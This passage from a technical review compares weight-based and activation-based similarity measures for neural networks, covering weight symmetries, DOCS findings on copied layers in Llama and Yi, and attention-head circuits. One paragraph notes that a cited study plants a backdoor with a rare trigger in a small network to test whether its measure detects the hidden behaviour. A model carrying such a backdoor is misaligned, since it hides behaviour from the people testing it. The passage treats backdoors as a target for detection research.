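$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,f'(x)\big]=2\,\langle T,T'\rangle+\operatorname{tr}(T)\operatorname{tr}(T').$$

The score is this average divided by the square root of $\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f'^2]$, and they derive the corresponding formula for polynomials of any degree. The extra term makes a difference. The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a plain tensor cosine of 0, but both are always positive and tend to agree to some extent, so the second version gives them 1/3. Both versions have the guarantee. (The formula treats every coordinate as normally distributed, so it is exact for layers without the constant coordinate. The fourth power of a constant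 1 averages 1, while that of a standard normal variable averages 3.)

This equality relies on the same assumption about the inputs as before. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, as in the first example, the true agreement between $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ is 0.87, not 1/3. Correcting for real data would take more than the covariance, because the score for a quadratic layer depends on averages of products of four input coordinates, and a wide layer has too many of these to list.

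Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues regard independence from the data as an advantage. Their main example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a rare trigger sets off and that ordinary test inputs would never reveal. They plant one in a small network to test the measure. Giving weight to directions that rarely appear in the data makes sense for finding backdoors, but it means that tensor similarity doesn't estimate activation similarity on real data. It isn't a data-free version of CKA either, even for isotropic inputs, because it compares outputs coordinate by coordinate, so rotating one network's outputs lowers the score. For a purely linear layer, it reduces to the ordinary cosine between $A$ and $B$, not between $A^{\top}A$ and $B^{\top}B$.

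The method works only for polynomial networks. ReLU, its smoother variants and the softmax function in standard attention are not polynomials, so the method excludes nearly all models in use. The replacement for softmax attention multiplies two simpler attention patterns, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree five. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that such networks perform comparably to standard transformers, but they acknowledge that nobody will have a reason to adopt them at scale if they turn out to be worse.

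The guarantee is also weaker for deep networks. Each added bilinear layer doubles the polynomial's degree, and the full tensor soon becomes too large to store. The method therefore works through the two networks one layer at a time, carrying forward a small matrix of inner products. It symmetrizes each layer separately, so it can fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer, another computes $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$, and each multiplies its two products in its second layer. Both output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ for every input, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low score doesn't prove that their functions differ.

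## Why networks that compute the same thing can have different weights

Symmetrizing a tensor removes one arbitrary choice in how a bilinear network stores its function. Ordinary networks have many such weight symmetries. In most of them, one weight matrix changes on its output side, and the matrix that receives its output changes on its input side to cancel the effect. A measure that is unaffected by one of these changes may therefore be affected by the other.

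Some symmetries only reorder or rotate the representation between the two matrices, which leaves activation CKA at 1. Others distort it by stretching, which lowers CKA even though the network computes the same function. A weight-only substitute for CKA should therefore stay the same under the first kind of symmetry and change under the second.

### Reordering neurons

*VeFA* (2025), which proposes a method of fine-tuning, works through a small example. Two hidden neurons have incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the output neuron gives them weights of 5 and 6. Swapping the hidden neurons gives

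$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\; W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}6&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

For any input, the two networks give the same output because the output neuron adds the same two terms in a different order. But the raw cosine between $W_1$ and $W_1'$, each treated as one long vector, is only 0.73. Their left singular vectors also differ, and *VeFA* reports that the best match between one from $W_1$ and one from $W_1'$ is about 0.74.

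Swapping two hidden neurons doesn't change the right singular vectors of $W_1$ or the product $W_1^{\top}W_1$. The weight score is therefore 1, and the principal angles between the row spaces are 0. The Procrustes distance is also 0 if the rotation acts on the neurons. The same measures can fail on $W_2$ because the swap reorders its inputs. For example, the weight score is 0.97 when the swap changes $W_2$ from (5, 6) to (6, 5), but 0 when it changes $W_2$ from (5, 0) to (0, 5).

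Reordering the neurons in two adjacent hidden layers permutes both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix between them. *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment* (Navon, Shamsian et al., 2024) gives the general rule as $W_m'=P_mW_mP_{m-1}^{\top}$, where each $P$ reorders one layer. A layer of 1,024 neurons has 1,024! possible orders, a number with 2,640 digits. Finding the orders that best match two networks is NP-hard, but a measure that doesn't depend on neuron order avoids this search.

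### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

Multiplying a positive number by 10 before or after ReLU gives the same result, and negative numbers become zero either way. You can therefore multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing what the network computes.

Suppose one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)$, and the next layer adds them. Scaling up the first neuron by 10 gives

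$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; W_1'=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\; W_2'=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The raw cosine between the first-layer matrices is 0.61, and the weight score is 0.28. The leading right singular vector moves from the second input to the first, so the overlap of the leading one-dimensional subspaces drops from 1 to 0. Only the full row space stays the same, because it is the whole plane in both cases.

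A weight score meant to predict activation CKA should fall after this rescaling, because the first neuron now dominates the hidden representation. For independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, activation CKA is also 0.28, both before and after ReLU. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a principled metric must be unaffected by any weight transformation that produces an equivalent model. This requirement is sensible for comparing functions but too strict for comparing representations.

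The available rescalings depend on the nonlinear function. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which catalogs weight symmetries, GELU and SiLU (smoother relatives of ReLU) allow none, and tanh allows only a change of sign. But many current language models use gated layers, which multiply two sets of neurons together and apply the nonlinear function to only one set, so the other can still be rescaled freely. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to make language models easier to store in low precision. A general rotation of the neurons would change what a gated layer computes, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains, because it mixes neurons that the nonlinear function and the multiplication treat separately.

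### Invertible changes inside an attention head

An attention head turns each token's vector $x$ into a query $W_Qx$ and a key $W_Kx$. It scores a pair of tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$ by the dot product of the first's query and the second's key, $x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kx'$, so the score depends on the weights only through the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_K$ with $GW_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(G^{-1})^{\top}W_Q$ leaves every score unchanged.

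Suppose an attention head of width 2 has identity query and key matrices, and let $G$ multiply the first key coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. Multiplying the corresponding query coordinates by 0.1 and 10 keeps the attention score at $x\cdot x'$. The raw cosine between the old and new key matrices and their weight score are both 0.71. For isotropic inputs, the activation CKA of the keys is also 0.71.

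The same freedom exists between the value matrix $W_V$, which determines what a head copies from each token, and the output matrix $W_O$, which writes the result to the residual stream. It also exists in LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that stores a weight update as a product of two narrow matrices. Comparing the products, such as $W_OW_V$, removes this ambiguity. $G$ also leaves the row space of a narrow factor unchanged, since the rows of $GW_K$ are combinations of the rows of $W_K$, and vice versa. Principal angles between the spaces that 64-wide heads read from a 768-wide stream therefore don't depend on $G$.

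Rotary position encoding, which most recent language models use, removes much of this freedom. It groups the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes $x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}RW_Kx'$, where $R$ depends on the distance between the tokens, so $G$ cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. The stretch in the example doesn't. At a relative rotation of 90 degrees, it changes the matrix between $x$ and $x'$ from

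$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.01\\100&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that only a rotation and a uniform scaling of each pair of coordinates remain. In a head of width 128, this leaves 128 free numbers for the queries and keys instead of 16,384. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom, and the older sinusoidal encoding, which adds position information to the input, adds no restrictions. Together with reordering whole heads, these are all the symmetries of an attention layer, except for a negligible set of unusual weights.

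Other design choices restrict the symmetries further. When several query heads share the same keys and values, as in grouped-query attention, the same transformation has to work for the whole group. Some models also normalize queries and keys before the rotary step. Van Breugel and colleagues note that if this normalization has a learned scale for each coordinate, the paired rotations no longer leave the network's output unchanged either.

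### Rotating the residual stream

RMS normalization divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. So rotating the residual stream of a transformer with this normalization doesn't change what the transformer computes, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is adjusted to compensate. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this and uses it to shrink language models. For a rotation $Q$, a matrix that reads from the stream changes from $W$ to $WQ^{\top}$, and one that writes to it changes from $W$ to $QW$.

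In two dimensions, let $Q$ be a quarter turn, which moves the stream vector (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Before the turn, a neuron with weights (1, 0) outputs 3. Rotating the weights too gives (0, 1), and the output is still 3. The old and new neurons have identical activations for every input, but their weight score and the overlap of their row spaces are both 0. Unlike the drop in the ReLU example, this is plainly an error for a measure of representation.

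The same $Q$ has to apply throughout the network, because every block adds its output to the same stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, notes that research on symmetries has focused on individual attention blocks and neglected this coupling across layers.

The weights need some preparation before they can be rotated. Most RMS normalizations include a learned scale for each coordinate, and a rotation would mix those coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard solution, which is to absorb the scales into the next weight matrix. The older layer normalization also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it affects the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. Ashkboos and colleagues convert such models to RMS normalization by moving the subtraction into the preceding matrices.

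Training may not pick a rotation at random, even though the network's function doesn't depend on the choice. Optimizers such as AdamW adjust each weight separately, so they may favor particular axes. Two networks trained separately may still end up with different axes.

### How the measures respond

The table shows how each measure responds when a symmetry changes a single matrix. For the first three symmetries, that matrix is the one whose output side changes, such as the first layer or a head's value matrix. For the residual rotation, it is a matrix that reads from the residual stream.

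| Measure | Reordering | ReLU rescaling | Invertible change in a head | Residual rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Procrustes, rotating neurons | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Procrustes, rotating inputs | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Procrustes, rotating both | same | changes | changes | same |
| CKA of weights, rows as neurons | changes | changes | changes | same |
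| Weight score | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Principal angles, full row space | same | same | same | changes |
| Principal angles, top right singular vectors | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Activation CKA of the layer's output | same | changes | changes | same |

Each symmetry changes the outputs of the matrices on one side and the inputs of those on the other. Comparing matrices that write to the residual stream, for example, requires a measure that ignores rotations of their outputs. A feed-forward layer's first matrix is subject to two symmetries, since its neurons can come in any order and its inputs in any rotation.

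#### Full row spaces and top singular vectors

An invertible change to a layer's outputs leaves the full row space of its weight matrix unchanged. But if the layer is at least as wide as its input, that row space is normally the whole input space, so every angle between two such row spaces is 0.

If $A$ and $B$ are invertible square matrices, then multiplying $A$ on the left by $G=BA^{-1}$ gives $B$. Any measure that is unaffected by all invertible changes on the output side therefore can't distinguish $A$ from $B$, whatever the two networks have learned.

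Keeping only the top $k$ right singular vectors makes the comparison informative again, but stretching the outputs can then change which vectors come first, as in the ReLU example. Rotating or reordering the outputs still has no effect, so the truncated subspaces are invariant to the same output-side changes as CKA.

The number of singular directions to keep, $k$, is hard to choose. *VeFA* found that the weight matrices in CLIP, RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium are full rank, but that roughly the top two-thirds of the singular directions hold more than 99% of the energy (the sum of squared singular values). Two random subspaces of that size would already have an overlap of 0.67, so a useful $k$ has to be much smaller, which means discarding directions that still contribute something.

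#### One-sided and two-sided Procrustes

The Procrustes distance depends on which side rotates. For two matrices of the same shape,

$$\min_R\|B-RA\|_F^2=\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2-2\|AB^{\top}\|_*,$$

$$\min_R\|B-AR\|_F^2=\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2-2\|A^{\top}B\|_*.$$

The top formula rotates the neurons and the bottom one rotates the inputs. For the single neurons $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1)$, $AB^{\top}$ is 0, so rotating the neurons leaves a squared distance of 2, the largest this distance can be for vectors of length 1. Rotating the inputs brings the distance to 0. A Procrustes distance between weights is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies which side is rotated.

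Rotating both sides might seem to solve the problem, since it ignores reordering and residual rotation at once. But orthogonal matrices on either side don't change the Frobenius norm, a fact that *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses to compress models. If $A=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and $B=U'\Sigma'V'^{\top}$, multiplying $A$ by $U'U^{\top}$ on the left and $VV'^{\top}$ on the right gives $U'\Sigma V'^{\top}$. The two matrices then have the same singular vectors, and no other pair of rotations brings them closer. The remaining squared distance is

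$$\sum_i(\sigma_i-\sigma_i')^2.$$

Two-sided Procrustes compares only singular values. The table shows that it ignores exactly the same symmetries as activation CKA, yet it gives a distance of 0 between layers that respond to entirely different input directions, as long as their singular values match. Ignoring the right symmetries is evidently not enough to make a measure useful.

Each pair of matrices gets its own rotations, but a real symmetry of the residual stream uses one rotation for the whole network. In a model with 8 billion parameters and a stream 4,096 wide, that rotation has about 8.4 million free numbers. A single rotation that lined up all the matrices of two such models would be strong evidence of similarity, because it has far too few free numbers to produce the match by itself.

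### Orthogonal weight matrices

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are square orthogonal matrices and both layers receive the same inputs $Z$. Their activations are $X=ZA^{\top}$ and $Y=ZB^{\top}$, so $Y=X(AB^{\top})$. Since $AB^{\top}$ is also orthogonal, one representation is a rotation or reflection of the other, and activation CKA is 1 for any inputs, isotropic or not. The weight score is also 1, because $A^{\top}A=B^{\top}B=I$. If $A$ is the identity and $B$ is a quarter turn, the raw cosine between $A$ and $B$ is 0, but the distances between inputs are the same in both representations.

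*DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) proves that CKA gives every pair of orthogonal matrices the same score, and treats this as a defect when the matrices are weights. Its index can tell orthogonal matrices apart because it matches individual neurons. But a constant score is correct for comparing the geometry of linear layers' representations, because every layer with orthogonal weights preserves the geometry of its inputs.

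Min and Wang's argument is stronger when a nonlinear function follows the linear layer, because the directions of individual neurons then matter. The identity matrix and its negative are both orthogonal, but for independent, normally distributed inputs, ReLU lowers the CKA of their outputs from 1 to 0.22, as it did for the single neurons with weights 1 and −1.

It's less clear that orthogonality explains their results on real models. When they applied CKA to the weights of the feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1 8B, many scores fell between 0.78 and 0.80, which they say is likely due to this property of orthogonal matrices. But these matrices connect 4,096 inputs to 14,336 neurons, so the neurons' weight vectors can't all be perpendicular. The chance level for unrelated random matrices of this shape is 0.78, which accounts for the bottom of the range without any appeal to orthogonality. (By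 the identity for linear layers, two random layers of this shape would also have an activation CKA of about 0.78 on isotropic inputs. The score would be accurate, but it would reveal nothing about learning.)

The query and output matrices in this model may be nearly orthogonal, but the direct evidence Min and Wang present doesn't establish it. They found that the average absolute cosine between different columns was mostly lower than in an identity matrix with a small perturbation. By a rough calculation, that average is about 0.036 for the perturbed identity matrix and about 0.012 for columns of 4,096 random numbers. A random matrix would therefore pass this test easily, although its singular values are far from equal.

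Min and Wang also argue that a measure need not ignore invertible linear transformations, because nobody expects weight matrices to undergo them. This is reasonable for ordinary neurons but wrong for an attention head's value and output matrices, where any invertible transformation of one leaves the model's function intact if the other is transformed to cancel it.

### When the function does determine the representation

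Symmetries describe which weights are possible, but training may favor some of them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze this exactly for networks with two linear layers, $y=W_2W_1x$. Only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so the hidden representation $W_1x$ can vary considerably without changing it. They describe all the weights that minimize the training error, and three subsets that satisfy an extra condition.

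| Solutions | Extra condition | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General | none | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | smallest $\|W_2W_1\|_F$ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | smallest $\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$ | fixed up to rotation |
| Minimum weight norm | smallest $\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$ | fixed up to rotation |

Here the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and "rotation" includes reflection. As an example of "almost arbitrary", one of their optimal solutions arranges the hidden representations of the inputs in the shape of an elephant.

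The simplest case is a network with two hidden neurons that has to copy two isotropic inputs to its outputs. Any invertible $W_1$ will do, provided that $W_2=W_1^{-1}$. One solution makes both matrices the identity, and another multiplies the first hidden neuron by 10 and the second by 0.1. They compute the same function, but their hidden representations have a CKA of 0.71. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the singular values of $W_1$, the total squared weight is

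$$\sigma_1^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\sigma_2^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2},$$

which is smallest when both singular values are 1. $W_1$ is then orthogonal, and by the argument above, all such solutions have representations with a CKA of 1.

Their general formula implies that $W_1^{\top}W_1$ is the same matrix in every minimum weight-norm solution for a given task, and that it depends only on the training data. The weight score and the activation CKA between any two of these solutions are therefore both exactly 1, while the raw cosine can take any value.

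Minimizing the representation norm doesn't provide the same guarantee, because it doesn't constrain the weights in directions where the inputs never vary. If the second input is always 0, neurons with weights (1, 0) and (1, 100) have identical activations but a weight score of 0.0001. If the inputs are isotropic, the two minimum-norm conditions select the same solutions, so this problem doesn't arise.

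Braun and colleagues also found that noise in the weights favors a fixed representation. The solutions it affects least are exactly those with the minimum representation norm. In the copying example, the part of the expected error that depends on the solution is 50 times larger for the stretched network than for the identity. Noise in the inputs doesn't favor a fixed representation, because its effect depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same however the hidden layer stores the information. Requiring good performance on new data doesn't favor one either.

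Weight decay, a routine part of training, pushes networks towards the minimum weight norm, so real networks that compute the same thing may have weights that differ less than they could. This is uncertain because the analysis covers only perfectly optimized linear networks and deliberately leaves out how training reaches a solution.

The results also show limits to what activation similarity can reveal about function. In simulations, Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among optimal solutions and compared their representations. Between the less constrained solutions, representational similarity fluctuated unpredictably even when the networks computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one network's representation from another's depended mainly on the type of solution, not on whether the networks computed the same function.

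Two networks can apply different readouts to the same representation and so produce different outputs. This is compatible with the proof by Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, that similar representations guarantee functional similarity, because they define functional similarity by what an ideal readout could extract from each representation. They agree that functional similarity does not guarantee similar representations, since networks can perform a task equally well while retaining different information irrelevant to it.

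Nonlinear networks have much of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits. They changed its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

They also tested four changes that preserve the outputs exactly: rescaling neurons, adding neurons with no outgoing weight, duplicating neurons while halving their outgoing weights, and altering weights in input directions that never occur in the data. The first three made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. The fourth did not, but it made them more sensitive to noise in the inputs. The fourth is also the most problematic for weight-only measures, because it can lower a weight-based score arbitrarily without changing any activation on the training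 data.

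## Comparing layers and attention heads inside one model

Layers of the same transformer are the easiest case for a weight-only measure, because they all read from and write to one residual stream. Each coordinate of the stream is the same coordinate for every layer, so nobody has to align anything before comparing what two layers read. Even rotating the stream does no harm. One rotation $Q$ applies to the whole network, so two matrices that read from the stream change together, from $A$ and $B$ to $AQ^{\top}$ and $BQ^{\top}$, and

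$$(AQ^{\top})(BQ^{\top})^{\top}=AB^{\top}.$$

The weight score, the principal angles between row spaces and the cosine between any two neurons' incoming weights all stay the same.

Even within one model, neurons have no fixed order. The learned normalization scales differ between layers, so careful researchers absorb them into the weights before comparing layers. Layers at different depths also receive different inputs, even though their coordinates match.

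### How DOCS compares two layers

Min and Wang designed the Distribution of Cosine Similarity (DOCS) to compare layers of language models. It represents each neuron by a vector in the residual stream. This vector contains the neuron's incoming weights if the weight matrix reads from the stream, or its outgoing weights if the matrix writes to it. For two layers with neuron vectors $a_1,\dots,a_p$ and $b_1,\dots,b_p$, the calculation has four steps.

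1. Compute the absolute cosine between every $a_i$ and every $b_j$.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, keep only its best match in the second, $s_i=\max_j|\cos(a_i,b_j)|$.
3. Fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values, to the $s_i$, and take its location, which is where the distribution peaks.
4. Do the same for the second layer's neurons and average the two locations.

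Suppose one layer has neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0, 2) and (−3, 0). Every neuron has a perfect match, so DOCS is 1 despite the differences in order, size and sign. If the second layer has (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, each neuron's best match has a similarity of 0.71, so DOCS is 0.71. The weight score is 1 in this second case because both layers preserve the geometry of their inputs.

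DOCS therefore measures whether two layers contain the same individual neurons, up to scale. Activation CKA depends on each neuron's scale, so we shouldn't expect DOCS to reproduce it even under ideal conditions.

The DOCS score also describes typical neurons, so two layers could share several hundred neurons and still look unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, each feed-forward layer has 14,336 neurons with 4,096 inputs each. By a rough calculation, two such layers with random weights would score about 0.062. If 5% of the neurons in each layer had exact copies in the other, the score would rise only to about 0.067.

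### What DOCS found in Llama, Gemma and Mixtral

Neighboring layers had the most similar weights in all the models Min and Wang examined, and similarity generally declined as layers got farther apart. In Gemma 2 27B it rose again for the most distant pairs, so the first and last layers resembled each other somewhat. Min and Wang suggest this is because both layers are closely connected to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words or word pieces.

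They also found blocks of similar layers. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward layers from 7 to 12 scored about twice as high with one another as other pairs did. The attention value matrices formed two clusters in several models:

| Model | Center of the middle cluster | Start of the late cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | around layer 10 | after layer 21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | around layer 10 | after layer 23 |
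| Gemma 2 9B | around layer 19 | after layer 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | around layer 19 | after layer 33 |

Min and Wang suggest that this pattern may be universal, although the late cluster is faint in some models and Llama 3.1 70B has more than two clusters.

Each layer of Mixtral has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. In many layers, one expert's weights differed clearly from the others'. Training may have sent a disproportionate share of the data to that expert, but the distribution of data was not checked.

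DOCS compares individual rows of the value matrices, but an invertible change inside a head can mix those rows without altering the model's function. Two heads that read the same plane could therefore score 0.71, as in the example above. This mixing would normally hide matches and rarely create them, so the clusters are probably real. A low score between two value matrices is much weaker evidence that they read different information.

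Min and Wang also ran a control in which they replaced Llama's weights with random ones. All eight measures they were comparing produced patternless heatmaps, so the architecture alone evidently doesn't create the blocks. Because every measure gave the same result, the control isn't evidence that DOCS is better than the others.

### Does a sharper heatmap mean a better measure?

The CKA scores that Min and Wang computed for Llama's feed-forward weights bunched between 0.78 and 0.80 and formed faint blocks and stripes far from the diagonal. The DOCS heatmap was cleaner. They measured the difference with the Gini coefficient, which shows how unevenly values are distributed. They calculated it for each layer's scores, excluding the layer's comparison with itself, and averaged the results over layers.

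| Measure applied to the weights | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| DOCS | 0.0745 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalization) | 0.0617 |
| Linear CKA | 0.0488 |
| SVCCA (CCA on the top singular directions) | 0.0225 |
| CCA and linear regression | 0.0098 |

A high Gini coefficient means that a few pairs of layers score much higher than the others, but not that those are the right pairs. For example, HSIC may have come second partly because it doesn't correct for the size of the weights, so layers with large weights score highly with everything.

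The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on a measure's chance level. Scores of 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.98 have a coefficient of 0.045. Subtracting 0.72 from each gives 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.26, which raises the coefficient to 0.34, although the same pair stands out by the same margin. For matrices of this shape, the chance level is 0.78 for CKA and about 0.06 for DOCS, so the comparison strongly favors DOCS from the start.

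CKA's scores probably varied more than DOCS's in absolute terms. The average gap between two scores is twice the product of the Gini coefficient and the mean score. This gap is about 0.08 for CKA, whose mean is near 0.78, and DOCS would need a mean of about 0.5 to match it. That seems too high for different layers, given that one cluster stood out by scoring twice as high as the rest. For comparison, every matrix in the base models scored above 0.7 against its instruction-tuned version. Debiased CKA, which removes the floor, was not among the eight measures, so it is unclear how much of DOCS's advantage comes from matching individual neurons.

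The low values for CCA and regression were predictable, because these measures compare only the spaces that the neurons span, and the neurons in every layer almost certainly span the whole input space. The small variation in the values may be numerical error.

### Copied layers in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat

A better test would use layers known to be related, and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, a language model from the Chinese company 01.AI, comes close to providing one. Min and Wang found that the feed-forward weights of its layer 9 closely matched those of layer 25, layer 10 matched layer 26, layer 11 matched layer 27, and so on. They inferred that the developers had repeated a section of the model, possibly to save on training.

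The developers had done this with an earlier model. *Yi* (2024) reports that they built the 48-layer Yi-9B by duplicating 16 middle layers of the 32-layer Yi-6B, then trained it on about 800 billion more tokens. If the copied block directly follows the original, each copy sits 16 layers after its source, the same offset that DOCS found.

The match is incomplete. The duplicated block in Yi-9B runs from layer 12 to layer 28, so layers 9 to 11 should lie outside it, and a different numbering of layers is unlikely to explain a gap of three. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat is a later model, and its developers may have copied a different block. Duplication is still by far the most likely explanation for a constant offset of 16. If so, the copies remained recognizable after much further training.

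The activations showed no sign of the repeated section. Min and Wang computed linear CKA between the outputs of the same feed-forward matrices for three different input texts, and each heatmap was fairly uniform.

The comparison applied DOCS, which matches individual neurons, to the weights and CKA, which compares overall geometry, to the activations. Because both the measure and the data differed, the result doesn't show that the information is in the weights and missing from the activations. Applying CKA to the weights, or a neuron-matching measure to the activations, would have separated the two effects.

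The inputs may also have been too short. Each heatmap used a single text, and these layers have 11,008 neurons. With a text of 50 tokens, ordinary CKA would be about 0.995 even for random activations. Real activations are far from random, so this figure is only a guide, but CKA has very little room to distinguish layers when neurons outnumber tokens so heavily.

The Yi case is good evidence that a weight-only measure can detect copying, but weaker evidence that it can detect similar function. A copied layer receives its input from a different depth than the original, so it may function differently with nearly the same weights. A high weight score would then correctly indicate the layers' shared origin but wrongly suggest that their activations are similar.

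### Why activations look alike at different depths

Min and Wang attribute the similarity of activations to residual connections. Each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so most of one layer's input carries over to the next. Layers with quite different weights can therefore have correlated activations because their inputs are correlated. As evidence, they note that in Llama 3.1 8B the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers have similar patterns of CKA across depth.

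*Yi* contains stronger evidence that blocks can change the residual stream very little. The enlarged model runs 16 of the original model's layers twice, and the cosine similarity between the input and output of those layers was close to 1. Before any further training, the enlarged model performed almost as well as the original, scoring 63.0 against 63.2 on the knowledge test MMLU and 31.3 against 32.5 on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

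Two layers with identical inputs can still have an activation CKA of 0 if the inputs are isotropic and the layers read perpendicular subspaces. Activation CKA also depends on the shape of the weight matrices. Random layers as wide as Llama's reach about 0.78 on isotropic inputs, because so many neurons capture nearly all of the input's geometry whatever their individual weights are. The figure would be higher for real inputs, which vary mostly in a few directions. Activation CKA between such wide layers therefore mainly compares their inputs.

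Attention heads are a fairer test of weight-based comparison than whole layers, because the directions a head reads affect its activations much more. Two random 64-wide heads reading the same 768-dimensional isotropic inputs have an activation CKA of only about 0.08.

### The projection kernel for attention heads

The projection kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues introduced for attention heads in January 2026, is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between two heads' subspaces. It equals the subspace overlap multiplied by the width of a head. In GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces score 5.33 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Unlike DOCS, it doesn't depend on how a head mixes its internal coordinates.

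Yamagiwa and colleagues compare subspaces mostly to find out whether one head passes information to another. If the subspace an earlier head writes to overlaps with the subspace a later head reads its keys from, the earlier head's output can influence where the later head attends. They make similar comparisons for queries and values.

The established measure for this purpose is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021. For an earlier head with $M=W_OW_V$ and the keys of a later head with $M'=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, it is

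$$\frac{\|M'M\|_F}{\|M'\|_F\,\|M\|_F}.$$

The composition score depends on singular values, which the projection kernel ignores. Suppose an earlier head writes in two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, and a later head reads the same two directions with singular values of 1 and 10. The subspaces are identical, so the projection kernel has its maximum value of 2, but the composition score is only 0.14. Now suppose the later head reads the earlier head's stronger direction with a singular value of 10 and an unrelated direction with a singular value of 1. The projection kernel falls to 1, and the composition score rises to 0.99.

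Neither measure is wrong in principle. The composition score estimates how much signal would get through if the inputs were isotropic. Real inputs are not isotropic, so a strong direction in the weights may carry little signal in practice. Which measure is more useful is an empirical question.

### Recovering known circuits

Yamagiwa and colleagues checked the projection kernel and the composition score against circuits that other researchers had identified by running models and intervening on them. In a two-layer model, previous-token heads, which copy information from the preceding token, feed induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and continue the text the same way. The projection kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, which connected the two leading previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was large for only one of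 these pairs and relatively high for many other pairs.

The projection kernel was tested on a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues mapped in 2023. Given "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". Name-mover heads copy the right name, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated one. The strongest links by projection kernel included those from an S-inhibition head in layer 8 to the queries of a name mover in layer 9 and of two backup name movers in layer 10, as the circuit requires. Links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads also appeared.

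The circuit's other known links, from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads, had a small projection kernel and were not among the 30 strongest links of that type. Most of the strongest links involving values were hard to interpret.

The weights of head 7 in layer 4 linked it strongly to so many other heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues suspected it simply passed on what it read at each position. They then ran the model, and the results supported this. The head put about 36% of its attention on its own position, the sixth-highest figure among the 144 heads. That is unusual outside the earliest layers, though far below the top head's 97%.

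The two measures agree fairly well over all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is a selection effect, because choosing pairs that are high on at least one measure lowers the correlation. Still, the measures evidently differ on which links are strongest, and those are the links researchers look at.

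The projection kernel also passed a check that needs no labeled circuits. Its scores were far from the distribution for random subspaces in comparisons between a head's output and what later heads read, and between two matrices of the same type. The scores were close to random when a later head's output matrix was compared with an earlier head's matrix of another type, such as its value matrix. Heads don't pass information along that route, so there is little reason to expect those subspaces to line up.

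Yamagiwa and colleagues then ranked all pairs by each measure and tested how well the top-ranked pairs identified heads with a known role. A perfect score is 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.25 in GPT-2 small, where 36 of the 144 heads have such a role.

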